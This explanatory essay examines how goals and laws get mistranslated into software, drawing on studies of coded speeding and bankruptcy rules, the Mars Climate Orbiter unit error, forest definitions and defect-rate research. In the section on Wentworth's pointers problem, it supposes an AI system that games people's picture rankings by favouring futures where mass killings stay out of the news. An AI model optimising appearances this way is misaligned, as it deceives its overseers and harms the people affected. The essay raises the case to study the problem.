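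The strictest reading would also catch drivers who were trying to comply. The Prius went over the limit on hilly ground even with its cruise control set to the limit, which Practical Ethics takes as a reason for some kind of buffer. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that the one who agreed did so only if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. These answers suggest that the programmers could see the intent gap they had created.

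Hartzog and colleagues think the trouble goes beyond counting. A police officer can decide at the roadside what to do about a driver who is rushing a patient to hospital, but a programmer must make every such decision in advance, without knowing which cases will come up. They point out that any model of the law and of the physical world is a simplification. In one example, a robotic car slides through a stop sign on snow and records that it stopped, because its wheels had stopped turning. The Airbus at Warsaw had a similar problem with wheel speed on a wet runway. The researchers add that legislators probably assumed enforcement would be expensive and therefore selective. They accept that automation would treat drivers more consistently and could reduce abuses of discretion, but they want a person to review the results at some stage.

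The researchers recommended that lawmakers or police write a detailed software specification and test the programs rigorously. At the conference where they presented the experiment, they also warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because seemingly minor details can change the outcome so much that someone with real authority to make rules should decide them. Harry Surden, a law professor who moderated the session, replied that software designers already make such decisions without much notice. According to Robohub, he said that the designers of tax software such as TurboTax make many judgments, and that the US tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

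France's tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority uses a program to calculate what each taxpayer owes. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes researchers working with the authority to modernise that program. They had to reverse-engineer the program's language, M, before they could define precisely what its instructions meant. They then developed a cleaner language, M++, and a compiler for both. They aim first to make the calculations faster and easier to audit, and eventually to prove them correct. Expressing the tax rules in a well-defined language also gives people a new way to examine and argue about the rules and, presumably, about the decisions programmers made when coding them.

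### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

The speeding experiment compared finished programs, so it gives only a limited view of how the programmers arrived at them. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) recorded the whole process in *Code-ifying the Law*. They asked 15 teams to turn the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into software that advises the public.

They wanted to test two common pieces of advice. One is to automate only laws that are clear and predictable, an idea that Surden had developed in detail. The other is to put a legal expert on the team. Six of the teams therefore paired a computer scientist with a legal expert, while the other nine had only computer scientists (five individuals and four pairs). The 19 computer scientists were advanced undergraduates, graduate students or recent graduates, and all had worked on software in industry. The six legal experts were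 second- or third-year law students with some professional experience.

Bankruptcy normally releases people from their debts, but the excerpt lists three kinds that survive it:

- debts arising from fraud by someone in a position of trust, embezzlement or larceny
- "domestic support" obligations, such as child support and alimony
- student loans, unless repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents

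Part of the excerpt is clear and part is vague. Courts agree that each kind of debt has to be considered separately, so a person who owes child support and a student loan will still owe the first but might be released from the second. They disagree on what "undue hardship" means. Most federal appeals courts follow the *Brunner* standard, which requires debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made a good-faith effort to repay. The remaining courts use a more lenient standard, under which they consider all the relevant circumstances.

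Each team had up to five hours and could use the internet. To save time on technical matters, the researchers supplied starter code for a small website with a start page, a page of questions and a page for the result. The teams first built a warm-up tool that advises newcomers on whether to wear a coat, then wrote the bankruptcy tool. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, along with conversations, messages and a copy of the code every thirty seconds. Then they tested each tool on imaginary debtors with different combinations of debts.

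| Result | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a legal expert (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| **The three kinds of debt** | | |
| Correct and complete advice | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or incomplete advice | 8 | 5 |
| **"Undue hardship"** | | |
| Left the phrase for the user to interpret | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Left out the exception altogether | 1 | 0 |
| Made the courts' standards stricter | 0 | 5 |
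| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Only two of the 15 tools handled the clear part correctly. Escher and colleagues conclude that including a legal expert did not lower the error rate. But one of nine tools succeeded in one group and one of six in the other, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. It does show that neither a clear rule nor a legal expert is enough to prevent mistakes.

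#### How the clear part went wrong

The computer scientists mostly thought the job was easy. "Maybe I'm missing something, but this seems very simple," one of them said. They spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. They tended to search for single words without mentioning bankruptcy. One looked up "dependents", found pages about tax and looked no further, although bankruptcy law defines the word differently.

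Several teams wrongly concluded that people could escape a debt for fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair noticed that this "doesn't seem right", but thought it was what the text meant. Some of the finished tools included this error. Other teams decided that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. These teams' tools asked about nothing else once a user reported owing child support, so someone who also had a student loan might never find out that a court could cancel it.

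The law students didn't make such mistakes when they talked about the statute directly. In each team, the law student interpreted the statute and the computer scientist wrote the code, and errors arose largely when the interpretation passed from one to the other. Spoken instructions often got garbled, so most teams turned to a written plan, usually an outline of questions with notes on what should follow each answer.

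These plans also had gaps. One outline didn't make clear whether a "yes" to the third question ended the interview or led to the next question. Several law students never explained what to do about a person with more than one kind of debt, so their partners had to guess, as the oak programmer did about missing readings. In another team, the law student's flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt for fraud. The researchers couldn't tell whether that student had misunderstood the law or drawn the chart badly.

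Once a plan existed, the computer scientists treated it as final. When one law student pointed out that the tool was jumping to the wrong question, the partner answered that any problem must be in the written questions, and the team did not change the tool. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In another case, a test revealed an error, but the error did not appear when the computer scientist reran the program with slightly different answers. The computer scientist declared that the tool was working, and the law student agreed to submit it.

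In both successful teams, the partners corrected each other. In the successful pair of computer scientists, one partner believed that the three parts of the excerpt depended on each other. The other looked up the citation, found an explanation from a consumer-law nonprofit and talked the first partner out of it. In the successful mixed team, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each program file did and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code. Their tool produced separate advice for each debt. Two cases can't establish that discussion caused the success, but all five computer scientists who worked alone, with nobody to disagree with them, got the structure wrong.

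#### How the vague part became harsher

None of the teams made up only of computer scientists recognised "undue hardship" as a legally ambiguous phrase. Six tools asked users whether it applied to them. That choice is partly defensible, since the teams were told to represent the excerpt faithfully, but it leaves the hardest question to users, who are the least able to answer it. Three teams found the *Brunner* standard in their research but left it out. Two others took their definition from the Americans with Disabilities Act, which uses the same phrase, even though the pages they read were about employers, not debtors.

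All six law students saw the ambiguity, and most tried to remove it. They believed a computer needs a definite rule, so they looked for the most clear-cut version of the law. Half of the mixed teams used only *Brunner*, the stricter of the two standards. Many of the law students then replaced its "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, about $30,000 a year for a household of four, although many courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not living in poverty. One tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have been more generous, allowing for small pleasures such as television or a pet.

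Like the 20% moisture level in the oak program, the poverty line in these tools replaces a judgment with a comparison between two numbers. All five teams that set such a threshold made the law harsher than it is in court, although a threshold could also be too generous. Escher and colleagues suggest investigating whether the result is regularly harsher. Only one law student refused to define the phrase, and that student's team programmed its tool to advise student debtors to consult a lawyer.

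#### How far the results carry, and what the teams thought of their tools

The participants were students or recent graduates working for a few hours, and nobody required them to analyse the requirements or write systematic tests. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those at nonprofits and at *hackathons*, where small teams build software in a day or so and the organisers release some of it to the public. They caution against applying the results to well-funded companies that have refined their products for decades. The study also covers only the United States, where past court decisions carry a lot of weight. Time pressure was probably not the main problem, since every team finished within four and a half hours, and more time might not have helped people who already believed they were done.

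After the task, 16 of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students said they were willing to put the tool on a website that gives legal advice to the public. The researchers then asked about using it in an overloaded local court, where clerks without legal training would record its output as the official outcome of a case. Fifteen of the computer scientists agreed to this use, but none of the law students did.

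One of the computer scientists who agreed did so on the condition that a lawyer first check each of the tool's ten or so possible outcomes. That check might catch a badly worded answer, but it could easily miss a question missing from the tool. Two computer scientists had discussed the law at length with their partners, and both refused to let their tools decide cases. One of them had helped build one of the two tools that handled all three debts correctly.

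## Why Python has no notion of an oak tree

The oak-watering program contains the word `Quercus`, but it would treat lamp posts the same way if their records contained that word. In *Alignment as Translation*, Wentworth gives Python's lack of any notion of "oak tree" as an example of his broader claim that high-level languages still resemble assembly code.

The two statements need separate tests, because a language could move far from assembly code without getting any closer to representing trees, as Python mostly has.

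### What disappeared between assembly code and Python

Suppose the parks department wants to average 1,000 soil moisture readings. To add them up in assembly code, the programmer might keep the memory address of the next reading in one register, the running total in another and the number of readings left in a third. The program copies a reading from memory, adds it to the total, moves the address forward by the size of one reading and subtracts one from the count. It then jumps back and repeats these instructions until the count reaches zero. If the programmer gets the size wrong, the program may add numbers made from parts of two neighbouring readings.

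In Python, the single expression `sum(readings)` adds up the numbers. The programmer chooses no registers, calculates no addresses and writes no jumps, and Python sets memory aside for the list and frees it afterwards. This makes programmers more productive and rules out some kinds of mistake. But the details Python handles are all about the computer. Nothing in the assembly program connected its numbers with water, soil or trees, and the Python program adds only the name `readings`, which could equally be given to a list of bus fares.

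### Backus's complaint and the replies

John Backus led the IBM group that created Fortran, one of the first widely used high-level languages, so people paid attention when he attacked such languages. He argued in his *1977 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, published in 1978, that they were complicated versions of the computer underneath. He described that computer, which he named after the mathematician John von Neumann, as a processor, a store and a tube between them. The tube carries one *word*, a small fixed-size group of bits, at a time. A program has to change the store by sending words back and forth through the tube, and many of those words are only the addresses of other words.

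Backus saw the same parts in the languages. Variables imitate the store's cells, control statements such as loops elaborate the machine's tests and jumps, and assignment statements imitate fetching, storing and arithmetic. His example was the *inner product* of two lists, which multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the results. A shopkeeper calculates one when working out a bill from a list of quantities and a list of prices. In Python, the old-fashioned way to write it is:

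```python
c = 0
for i in range(n):
    c = c + a[i] * b[i]
```

For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 6, 5, 4, the variable `c` goes from 0 to 6, then 16, then 28. Backus complained that people have to run such a program in their heads to understand it. He proposed a *functional* style, in which programmers combine operations on whole lists. His version pairs up the lists to get (1, 6), (2, 5) and (3, 4), multiplies each pair to get 6, 10 and 12, and adds the results to get 28. No variable changes. He wanted programmers to think in "the larger conceptual units of the task at hand".

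In *A review of the 1977 Turing Award Lecture by John Backus*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra accused Backus of "aggressive overselling". Dijkstra argued that people must be able to understand a program without executing it, just as a machine must be able to execute it without understanding it. Logical rules can define what a program means without referring to a machine. In the loop above, for instance, a reader can check that `c` always equals the sum of the products so far without thinking about storage cells. Dijkstra suspected that Backus was really objecting to "his own clumsy way of trying to understand" ordinary programs.

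John McCarthy, who invented the language Lisp, preferred the functional style, but Backus's polemic irritated him enough that he defended the other side. In *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), he pointed out that Backus's inner product makes no sense for empty lists, whereas the loop correctly gives zero, the amount owed by a customer who buys nothing. He also bet that, in the long run, people could do without variables only by writing obscure programs.

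He seems to have won that bet. Sitaker (2007), in *Why John Backus Was on the Wrong Track*, observes that nearly all the systems inspired by the lecture soon brought named variables back. Sitaker also rewrites the example in a single line of more modern Python:

```python
sum(ai * bi for ai, bi in zip(a, b))
```

Here `zip` pairs up the lists, as in Backus's version, but the things being multiplied still have names. Sitaker counts improvements over the loop in five of the seven respects that Backus complained about, and gives most of the credit to *garbage collection*, the automatic freeing of memory that a program no longer needs. With it, a single word can stand for a list or table of any size, and the programmer can pass that word around without worrying about when to free the memory.

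So "similar to assembly code" was a fairer description of the languages of 1977 than of Python now, and Dijkstra would say that even then its fairness depended on the reader. But the whole dispute was about lists and numbers. Backus's "larger conceptual units" were things like vectors and matrices, and none of the versions of the inner product would help a programmer say what an oak tree is.

### The same program under another name

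A language's definition gives the effect of each statement on the program's *state*, which is roughly the set of values that its variables hold at a given moment. If `height` is 10, the statement `height = height + 2` produces a state in which `height` is 12. The definition covers numbers, text, lists and functions, but it has no rules about metres or trees. A programmer can therefore replace the names in a program without changing what it calculates, as in these two classes (a *class* is a template for a kind of object):

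```python
class OakTree:
    def __init__(self, height):
        self.height = height
    def grow(self, metres):
        self.height = self.height + metres

class G1073:
    def __init__(self, a):
        self.a = a
    def f(self, b):
        self.a = self.a + b
```

A program that prints the name of the class would produce different output after the renaming. Otherwise the two versions behave identically, and `G1073` could just as well represent a bank account. Both versions let a ten-metre tree grow by 5,000 metres without an error. The programmer could add a fact about oaks to the class by limiting the height to 40 metres, but after renaming, the code would only limit a number to 40.

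In his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the AI researcher Drew McDermott worried about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called *wishful mnemonics*. As Mitchell recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott suggested that a researcher test a main loop called "UNDERSTAND" by renaming it "G0034" and seeing whether anybody still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. Mitchell sees the same habit in researchers who name AI benchmarks after the skills they hope the benchmarks test.

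In another of McDermott's examples, a program represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that if somebody replaced every label with a random symbol, no reader could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers. Yudkowsky asks whether someone who lost a piece of knowledge could regenerate it. If somebody deleted the genus from the record of tree 412, the oak program could not restore it, but a gardener could do so by looking at the leaves.

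McDermott was criticising people who claimed too much for their programs. A programmer who writes `OakTree` usually just wants to help the next programmer. But readers may mistake the name for evidence that the code does what the name suggests.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asks where the meaning of such symbols could come from. A computer manipulates symbols by their shape alone, which in practice means their pattern of bits. People can interpret the symbols, but Harnad calls that meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in their heads, like the meaning of the words in a book. He compares the computer to someone learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. A learner who already speaks another language might eventually succeed, as codebreakers do, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Someone trying to learn a first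 language this way would only ever find unknown words defined by other unknown words.

Harnad thought the common reply, that the symbols only need connecting to the world in the right way, badly underestimated the job. Calling two animals "horse" and a mule something else requires picking out the features that reliably separate horses from everything similar, whereas telling two horses apart only requires comparing how they look. He proposed that a system learn detectors for such features from its senses and attach basic names to them. It could then build other terms by description, in the form "an X is a Y that is Z". This resembles Jackson's method of defining terms from ground terms, but Jackson relies on people to recognise the basic things, while Harnad wants the system to do it.

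Harnad, writing about the mind, concluded that thinking cannot consist of symbol manipulation alone. Symbol manipulation is often enough for software. A payroll program does not need to understand wages, as long as the people who enter the numbers and the people who read them agree on what they mean.

### A number without its unit

People working on NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter did not agree on what one number meant. The spacecraft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. It reached Mars on 23 September 1999, passed behind the planet while firing its main engine, and never made contact again.

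NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the orbiter's loss to a program on the ground. The orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. When the wheels built up too much momentum, it fired small thrusters to slow them down, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. The ground program calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to work out where the orbiter was.

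The navigators' software required the figure in newton-seconds, but the ground program supplied it in pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so for a push of 10 pound-seconds, the file should have contained 44.5. It contained 10 instead, which the software treated as 10 newton-seconds. The software therefore underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. Its arithmetic was correct throughout, because 10 is a valid number in either unit.

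Each error was small, but sunlight on the orbiter's lopsided solar array built up momentum so quickly that the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. After nine months, the navigators were aiming for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres in the final week and to 110 an hour before the engine fired. When they redid the calculation afterwards with the right units, they got 57 kilometres, which was below the minimum of about 80 that the spacecraft could survive.

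An interface specification required newton-seconds, though people often tell this story as if nobody had written the unit down. The software on the spacecraft used that unit correctly, but NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) reports that neither the programmers nor the testers of the ground software used the specification properly. The document stated the unit and the navigators knew it, but it was not attached to the number.

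Errors in the file's format also kept the navigators from using it for the first four months, until engineers fixed them. The wrong unit was harder to find, because a file with the wrong unit looks just like a correct one. The navigators started using the repaired files in April 1999 and could tell within a week that something was wrong. But they measured the spacecraft's speed only along the line to Earth, and most of each push went sideways. They raised their concerns informally, and the project never resolved them. NASA's board listed eight contributing causes, including poor training and too few navigators, so a better programming language might not have saved the mission.

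A better language could still have helped. F#, for example, lets programmers attach units to numbers, so the code records a little more about what the numbers measure, and its compiler rejects a program that adds pound-seconds to newton-seconds. This works only if somebody attaches the right unit, and the unit would also have to be kept when one organisation's software passes a file to another's.

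### Four ways to have a concept

Whether a language or program "has" the concept of an oak tree depends on what counts as having it. It could *name* oaks, *store facts* about them, such as that they produce acorns, *recognize* them in photographs or other sensor data, or *use* the concept to pursue a goal, for instance by choosing actions that keep oaks alive. A person who looks after trees does all of these with what feels like one idea, but software often does one without the others.

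*Object-oriented* languages, including Python, let programmers organise code around things like trees and customers, which can look like an obvious counterexample to Wentworth. A programmer can declare that `OakTree` is a kind of `Tree`, and it then inherits everything written for trees. Python does this by looking in `Tree` for any operation missing from `OakTree`. This lookup rule doesn't ensure that what is true of trees in the code is true of real oaks. If the programmer wrote an operation that drops every oak's leaves in autumn, it would also apply to the holm oak, which is evergreen.

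Ireson-Paine recommends McDermott's paper to people who model the world with inheritance, and also points to its passages on objects that change. One is about a barn that burned down and was rebuilt. The parks department would face the same question if a storm snapped tree 412 and a new trunk grew from the stump. Somebody would have to decide whether it was still tree 412 and whether its planting date still applied.

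Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984, made much greater use of stored facts. His team wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand in a logical language, and a program drew conclusions from it. From the statements that every tree is a plant and that plants eventually die, Cyc could infer that trees die. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, writing about 30 million such statements took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, found commercial uses for it, but Cyc never reached the point Lenat had hoped for, where it would learn most new things by reading.

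Cyc also does better on McDermott's test than a lone `OakTree` class. Cyc has millions of statements, so someone might work out which random symbol stood for "tree" from the pattern of its links. But, like Harnad's codebreaker, that person would be relying on what they already knew about trees.

The Wolfram Language is the most direct counterexample to the idea that programming languages contain nothing about the world. It comes with data on countries, chemicals, plant species and other things, so a programmer can look up an oak's scientific classification without having to enter it. Its built-in function `ImageIdentify` identifies what is in a photograph. But a programmer who wanted to know which oaks need water this week would still have to choose what to measure and which readings mean that a tree needs water.

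In Inform 7, a language for writing text adventure games, the source code itself looks like English:

```text
The Garden is a room. An oak tree is in the Garden.
It is fixed in place.
```

That is enough to produce a garden that the player can visit and a tree that the player can see but not pick up. Inform has built-in notions of rooms, containers, doors and people, which bring it closer to human concepts than Python, as Backus's functional style was not. This works because the oak exists only in the game. If the author doesn't mention roots, the tree has none, and the program can't be wrong about them. The parks department deals with real trees, so its program can be wrong.

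An image classifier provides the recognition that the others mostly lack, and a Python program can call one in a single line. But the standard set of 1,000 categories from the ImageNet competition includes acorns and no oak trees, so the department would need a classifier trained on labelled photographs of oaks. The ability to recognise oaks would then be in the numbers adjusted during training. Python would only have the computer multiply and add those numbers, largely in inner products like the one in Backus's example. In Wentworth's terms, the people who labelled the photographs supplied the translation as examples.

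Wentworth doubted in 2020 that examples would be enough, because there is no particular reason for software to generalise from them as people would. He thought some designs probably would divide up the world as people do, since different people agree on most objects. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, and language models have learned concepts that look much more like human ones. Python itself still has no such concepts, though a Python program can call a model that has learned them, just as it can read a thermometer.

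| System | Name | Stored facts | Recognition | Use in pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python class `OakTree` | Yes | Those the programmer adds | No | Only in other code the programmer writes |
| Cyc | Yes | Very many | No | Mainly for answering questions |
| Wolfram Language | Yes | Many | In photographs | Only in code the programmer writes |
| Inform 7 | Yes | Those the author adds | Not needed in a game | Within the game |
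| Image classifier trained on oaks | A label | No | In photographs | No |
| Lift controller, for "the car is near the second floor" | A bit in memory | No | Through a sensor | Yes |

The lift controller differs from the other examples because, although it has no facts about floors, its sensor detects the right situation and its program uses that information to stop the car. In this narrow respect, it comes closer to having a concept of the second floor than Cyc does to having a concept of an oak. This is possible because Jackson's engineer reduced the concept to one switch in advance, and the controller will fail whenever the switch wrongly indicates whether the car is at the floor.

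Python has no notion of an oak tree in any of the four senses, but a program written in Python can have one in several of those senses if people supply the facts, labels or sensors.

### Where a forest starts

A good enough programming language might include concepts such as "tree" from the start. In *The Quest for Runware*, the computer scientists David Harel and Marron think that programming can come much closer to the way people think. Their example is telling an unmanned aircraft to fly from New York to Vienna via Paris, which leaves out nearly everything about flying but is exact enough to execute. They also want people to be able to add a rule, such as a ban on some kind of update, without changing the rest of the program. But their sample requirements still rely on shared terms, such as "sampling station", that somebody has to define. The flight instruction works because people have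 already tied "Paris" to a set of coordinates.

Wentworth doubts that much-higher-level languages will solve the problem, and asks how anybody would formally define "tree" in terms of low-level observations. Governments and scientists have attempted something similar with forests. For a satellite image, the usual definition comes down to one comparison:

```python
is_forest = tree_cover > 10
```

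Here `tree_cover` is the percentage of a patch of land that trees cover. *Conservation policy and the measurement of forests* (Sexton et al., 2016) counted more than 800 official definitions of forest that a satellite could measure, all of which relied on such a percentage. Under the UN's climate convention, the threshold for a forest may be from 10% to 30%.

They applied both ends of that range to the same high-resolution map of tree cover, and the two forest areas differed by 19.3 million square kilometres, about 13% of the Earth's land. Earlier satellite estimates of the world's forest had ranged from 32.1 to 41.4 million square kilometres, so changing one number in the definition shifts the total by about twice the gap between the lowest and highest of them. In the tropics alone, the land that counts as forest under one definition but not the other holds 45.2 billion tonnes of carbon,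 which the researchers valued at $1 trillion.

According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Is That a Forest?*, clouds, shadows and the complicated structure of forests cause only small errors compared with the choice of definition, so better satellites would not settle the disagreement. It is mostly about savannahs, shrublands, mountain ridges and the northern taiga, where trees are sparse. People can agree on how many trees such a place has and still disagree about whether it is a forest.

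No single threshold suits everybody either. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses 10% tree cover, which has helped conservationists include savannahs in programmes to protect forests. But the World Resources Institute points out that under this rule, half a hectare of dense forest would still qualify after losing as much as nine-tenths of its tree cover. A program that raised an alarm only when land stopped counting as forest would miss loggers removing most of the trees. A 30% threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but exclude savannahs that people want to protect.

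The FAO's full definition is even harder to program because it includes land cleared by loggers if people expect the trees to grow back within a few years. No image taken today can show whether they will. Jackson and Zave would not accept such a condition in a specification because it depends on the future.

Sexton and colleagues recommend measuring things that matter more directly, such as the amount of carbon or the state of the ecosystem. This works for someone who wants to limit climate change, but someone who wants a forest to walk in cares about something else. Oaks are an easier case because botanists largely agree on what belongs to the genus *Quercus*, so a programmer can borrow their definition. Many of the words people use for what they want, such as "healthy", "safe" or "young", are more like "forest" in that they lack a widely agreed definition.

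### Goals about things nobody observes directly

Even if people agreed on a definition of a healthy oak, they would still have to infer whether a particular oak was healthy from its leaves, bark and soil. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's goals mostly concern *latent variables*, the parts of a world model that a person infers instead of observing. For example, the brain infers a tree from the light that reaches the eyes. Even the best possible reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in the tree from a video of it.

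He models a person as an agent who chooses actions to maximise

E[*u*(*X*)]

*X* stands for the variables in the person's world model, most of them latent. The function *u* gives the value the person places on each way those variables could turn out. *E* is the probability-weighted average over what the person considers possible. The person never needs to calculate all of *u*, only how an action would change it, so someone can care about strangers' happiness without ever having thought about them individually.

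A person's behaviour is a poor guide to what they want, because their choices depend on estimates and will never affect some of the things they value. Wentworth gives the example of hoping that somebody who went missing ten years ago is living happily. Someone with this hope may never find out whether it came true, but still wants it to be true, not just to believe it.

An AI system that aimed at people's estimates could therefore go badly wrong. In Wentworth's example, a system asks people to rank pictures of possible futures. People rank a future low if they notice mass graves in it, which they would mostly see in pictures of news reports. The system may then learn to favour futures in which mass killings stay out of the news. Similarly, if the parks department judged a tree-care program by photographs of green leaves, the program could score well with heavily fertilised trees whose trunks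 were rotting.

Aiming at the actual state of the world instead of anybody's estimate of it may not work, because *X* consists of variables in the person's model, and some of them may not correspond to anything outside it. Wentworth's example is somebody who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, though there may be no ghosts. An AI system that adopted this person's world model would make bad predictions, but a more accurate model might contain nothing for the goal to refer to. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model correspond to, and what "correspond" should mean.

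He doesn't think the answer is always "nothing". Trees are one of his more hopeful cases, because the same pattern occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree reveals something about others. An alien with a very different world model could notice this pattern too, since recognizing it helps with prediction. If so, the missing concept of an oak may be one of the easier ones to supply. "Needs water" should be harder, because it depends partly on what the parks department considers an acceptable loss.

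Jackson's ground terms deal with part of this problem, but only if people can find terms they recognise reliably and will accept in place of their original words.

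## How often the translation goes wrong, and where

Accidents like the one at Warsaw show how a translation can fail but not how often, because nobody investigates the landings that go well. To estimate a rate, researchers count the defects in a whole body of code and usually divide by its length. Published figures range from more than 100 defects per thousand lines to fewer than one, largely because people start counting at different times and count different things.

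### Defects per thousand lines

Programmers correct most of their mistakes before anyone else sees the code, so the highest defect counts come from programmers who log their own mistakes. Watts Humphrey, a former IBM manager, designed the Personal Software Process, a course in which programmers record every defect they find, including those they fix a minute later. He reported that 810 experienced developers averaged about 120 defects per thousand lines of code when they started the course. The best 1% averaged about 11. Many of the defects were slips that a compiler would have rejected at once, such as a missing bracket, but each was counted the same as a serious error, such as a wrong stopping distance for a lift.

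*Quality Is Free*, an analysis of data from these classes, found that nearly a quarter of the defects the programmers detected remained when they began *unit testing*, or running each part of a program on its own. If that share held for Humphrey's 810 developers, about 30 defects per thousand lines would have reached unit testing. Neither figure includes defects that nobody detected.

*An analysis of errors and their causes in system programs* (Endres, 1975) examines errors that IBM's testers found at a later stage, in the operating system DOS/VS. According to *Bugs, errors and causes from an 1975 paper* (Ghinda, 2023), the testers recorded 740 problems in about 190,000 instructions, and 432 of these were program errors. That is 2.3 errors per thousand instructions, around a fiftieth of Humphrey's figure.

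The programmers at IBM were not necessarily fifty times better. Simmons (1975), in *Automatic Documentation System Extension to Multi-Manufacturers' Computers*, points out that the records covered only five months of formal testing. A typical job also added or changed about 50 instructions in an existing module of about 200, so dividing the errors by only the new and changed instructions could raise the rate about fourfold.

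After release, the number of reported defects also depends on how much the program is used. Jones (2021), in *Analysis of some Work Breakdown Structure projects*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, calls defects per thousand lines meaningless without data on usage. A program may have no reported defects because nobody uses it, or a great many because millions of people do. The oak-watering function had two obvious faults in eleven lines, or about 180 per thousand, but a city would never encounter either if its records had a planting date for every oak and included no trees still waiting to be planted.

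Researchers can search the code for faults instead of relying on users to find them. Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Faults in Linux 2.6*, used automatic checkers and found that faults per line had fallen while the Linux operating system more than doubled in size. These checkers look for recognisable patterns, such as a program using memory that it has already freed. They allow a fair comparison between versions of Linux, but they would miss a driver that did the wrong thing without matching any of the patterns.

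### Errors in spreadsheets

Many people who don't call themselves programmers translate goals into spreadsheet formulas. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews the research on how well they do it. Errors are rare in any one cell, but a large spreadsheet very probably has at least one wrong bottom-line value. The errors are extremely hard to detect, and developers and companies are far too confident that their spreadsheets are right.

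Even if few cells are wrong, most spreadsheets can contain an error, because the chances accumulate. Suppose each of 100 formulas independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so about 63% of such spreadsheets contain an error. At 5% per formula, more than 99% do. Many people would guess only 15% or 20%, which may be one reason for the overconfidence.

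In laboratory experiments where people built spreadsheets from word problems, 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could catch every mistake. The error rate per cell was at least 1% to 2%, and a rate of 1.4% would produce errors in about 51% of 50-cell spreadsheets.

Spreadsheets in real use are harder to check than answers to a word problem, which has a known solution. A manager forecasting next year's sales, for example, may have built the formulas around the wrong question. In one weighted average of audits since 1995, 94% of spreadsheets had errors, while a simple average over a dozen studies came to 46%. Auditors miss errors, so the lower figure may understate the problem. Neither percentage measures the damage the errors did, because one wrong cell can change a total by a penny or by a million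 pounds.

### Misunderstandings and slips

A total error count doesn't show which step of the translation went wrong. If most errors are slips in writing code, better languages and tools could prevent them, but a programmer who misunderstands the problem could write exactly the code they intended and still get the wrong result.

Endres's study is a common source for the claim that misunderstanding accounts for about half. He divided the program errors into three groups:

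| Where the error lay | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem and the ways to solve it | 46% | Timing and communication between processes; the functions the system should offer; the machine's configuration |
| Writing the solution as code | 38% | Wrong initial values; miscounting; wrong addresses or names |
| Other | 16% | Incompatible versions of modules; missing comments; misspelt messages |

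Endres concluded that better programming techniques could prevent only half of the mistakes. For the rest, he recommended better ways of defining problems, more training in basic system concepts, and making suitable algorithms available.

The first group covers more than misread goals, though. An operating system manages a computer, so much of the "problem" that its programmers have to understand is the computer itself. The largest part of the group, 17% of all the errors, concerned how processes behave and communicate while they run. A programmer could know what IBM's customers wanted and still make such an error. Another 12% concerned the functions that the system should offer, which is probably the category closest to a misread goal.

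Different people might also have sorted the same errors differently. *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (Gerhart, 1976) shows how hard it is to classify errors, using a short loop from a book on structured programming. The loop searches a table, moving to the next entry while two conditions hold: it has not gone past the end, and the current entry is not the wanted one. Suppose the table has 50 entries and the wanted one is missing. At entry 51 the first condition is false, so the loop should stop. It did with one compiler, but with the others the program went on to check the second condition, looked for an entry 51 that did not exist, and ended with an error. The definition of the programming language, PL/I, allowed both behaviors.

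Gerhart gives twelve ways to describe this error, including that the writers didn't know PL/I well enough, that the language was badly designed, that the manuals gave no warning, and that nobody had tested the program. The first of these might go under "understanding" and the last under neither heading. She found IBM's classification well structured overall, but had trouble telling what its most detailed categories meant or whether they overlapped.

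In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined 387 software errors found while engineers were assembling and testing the systems of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. About half of the errors could have endangered the spacecraft. Lutz sorted them into *internal* faults within one module, *interface* faults between a module and the rest of the system, and *functional* faults, in which the software did something other than what its function required. Functional faults were the most common, and very few faults were internal.

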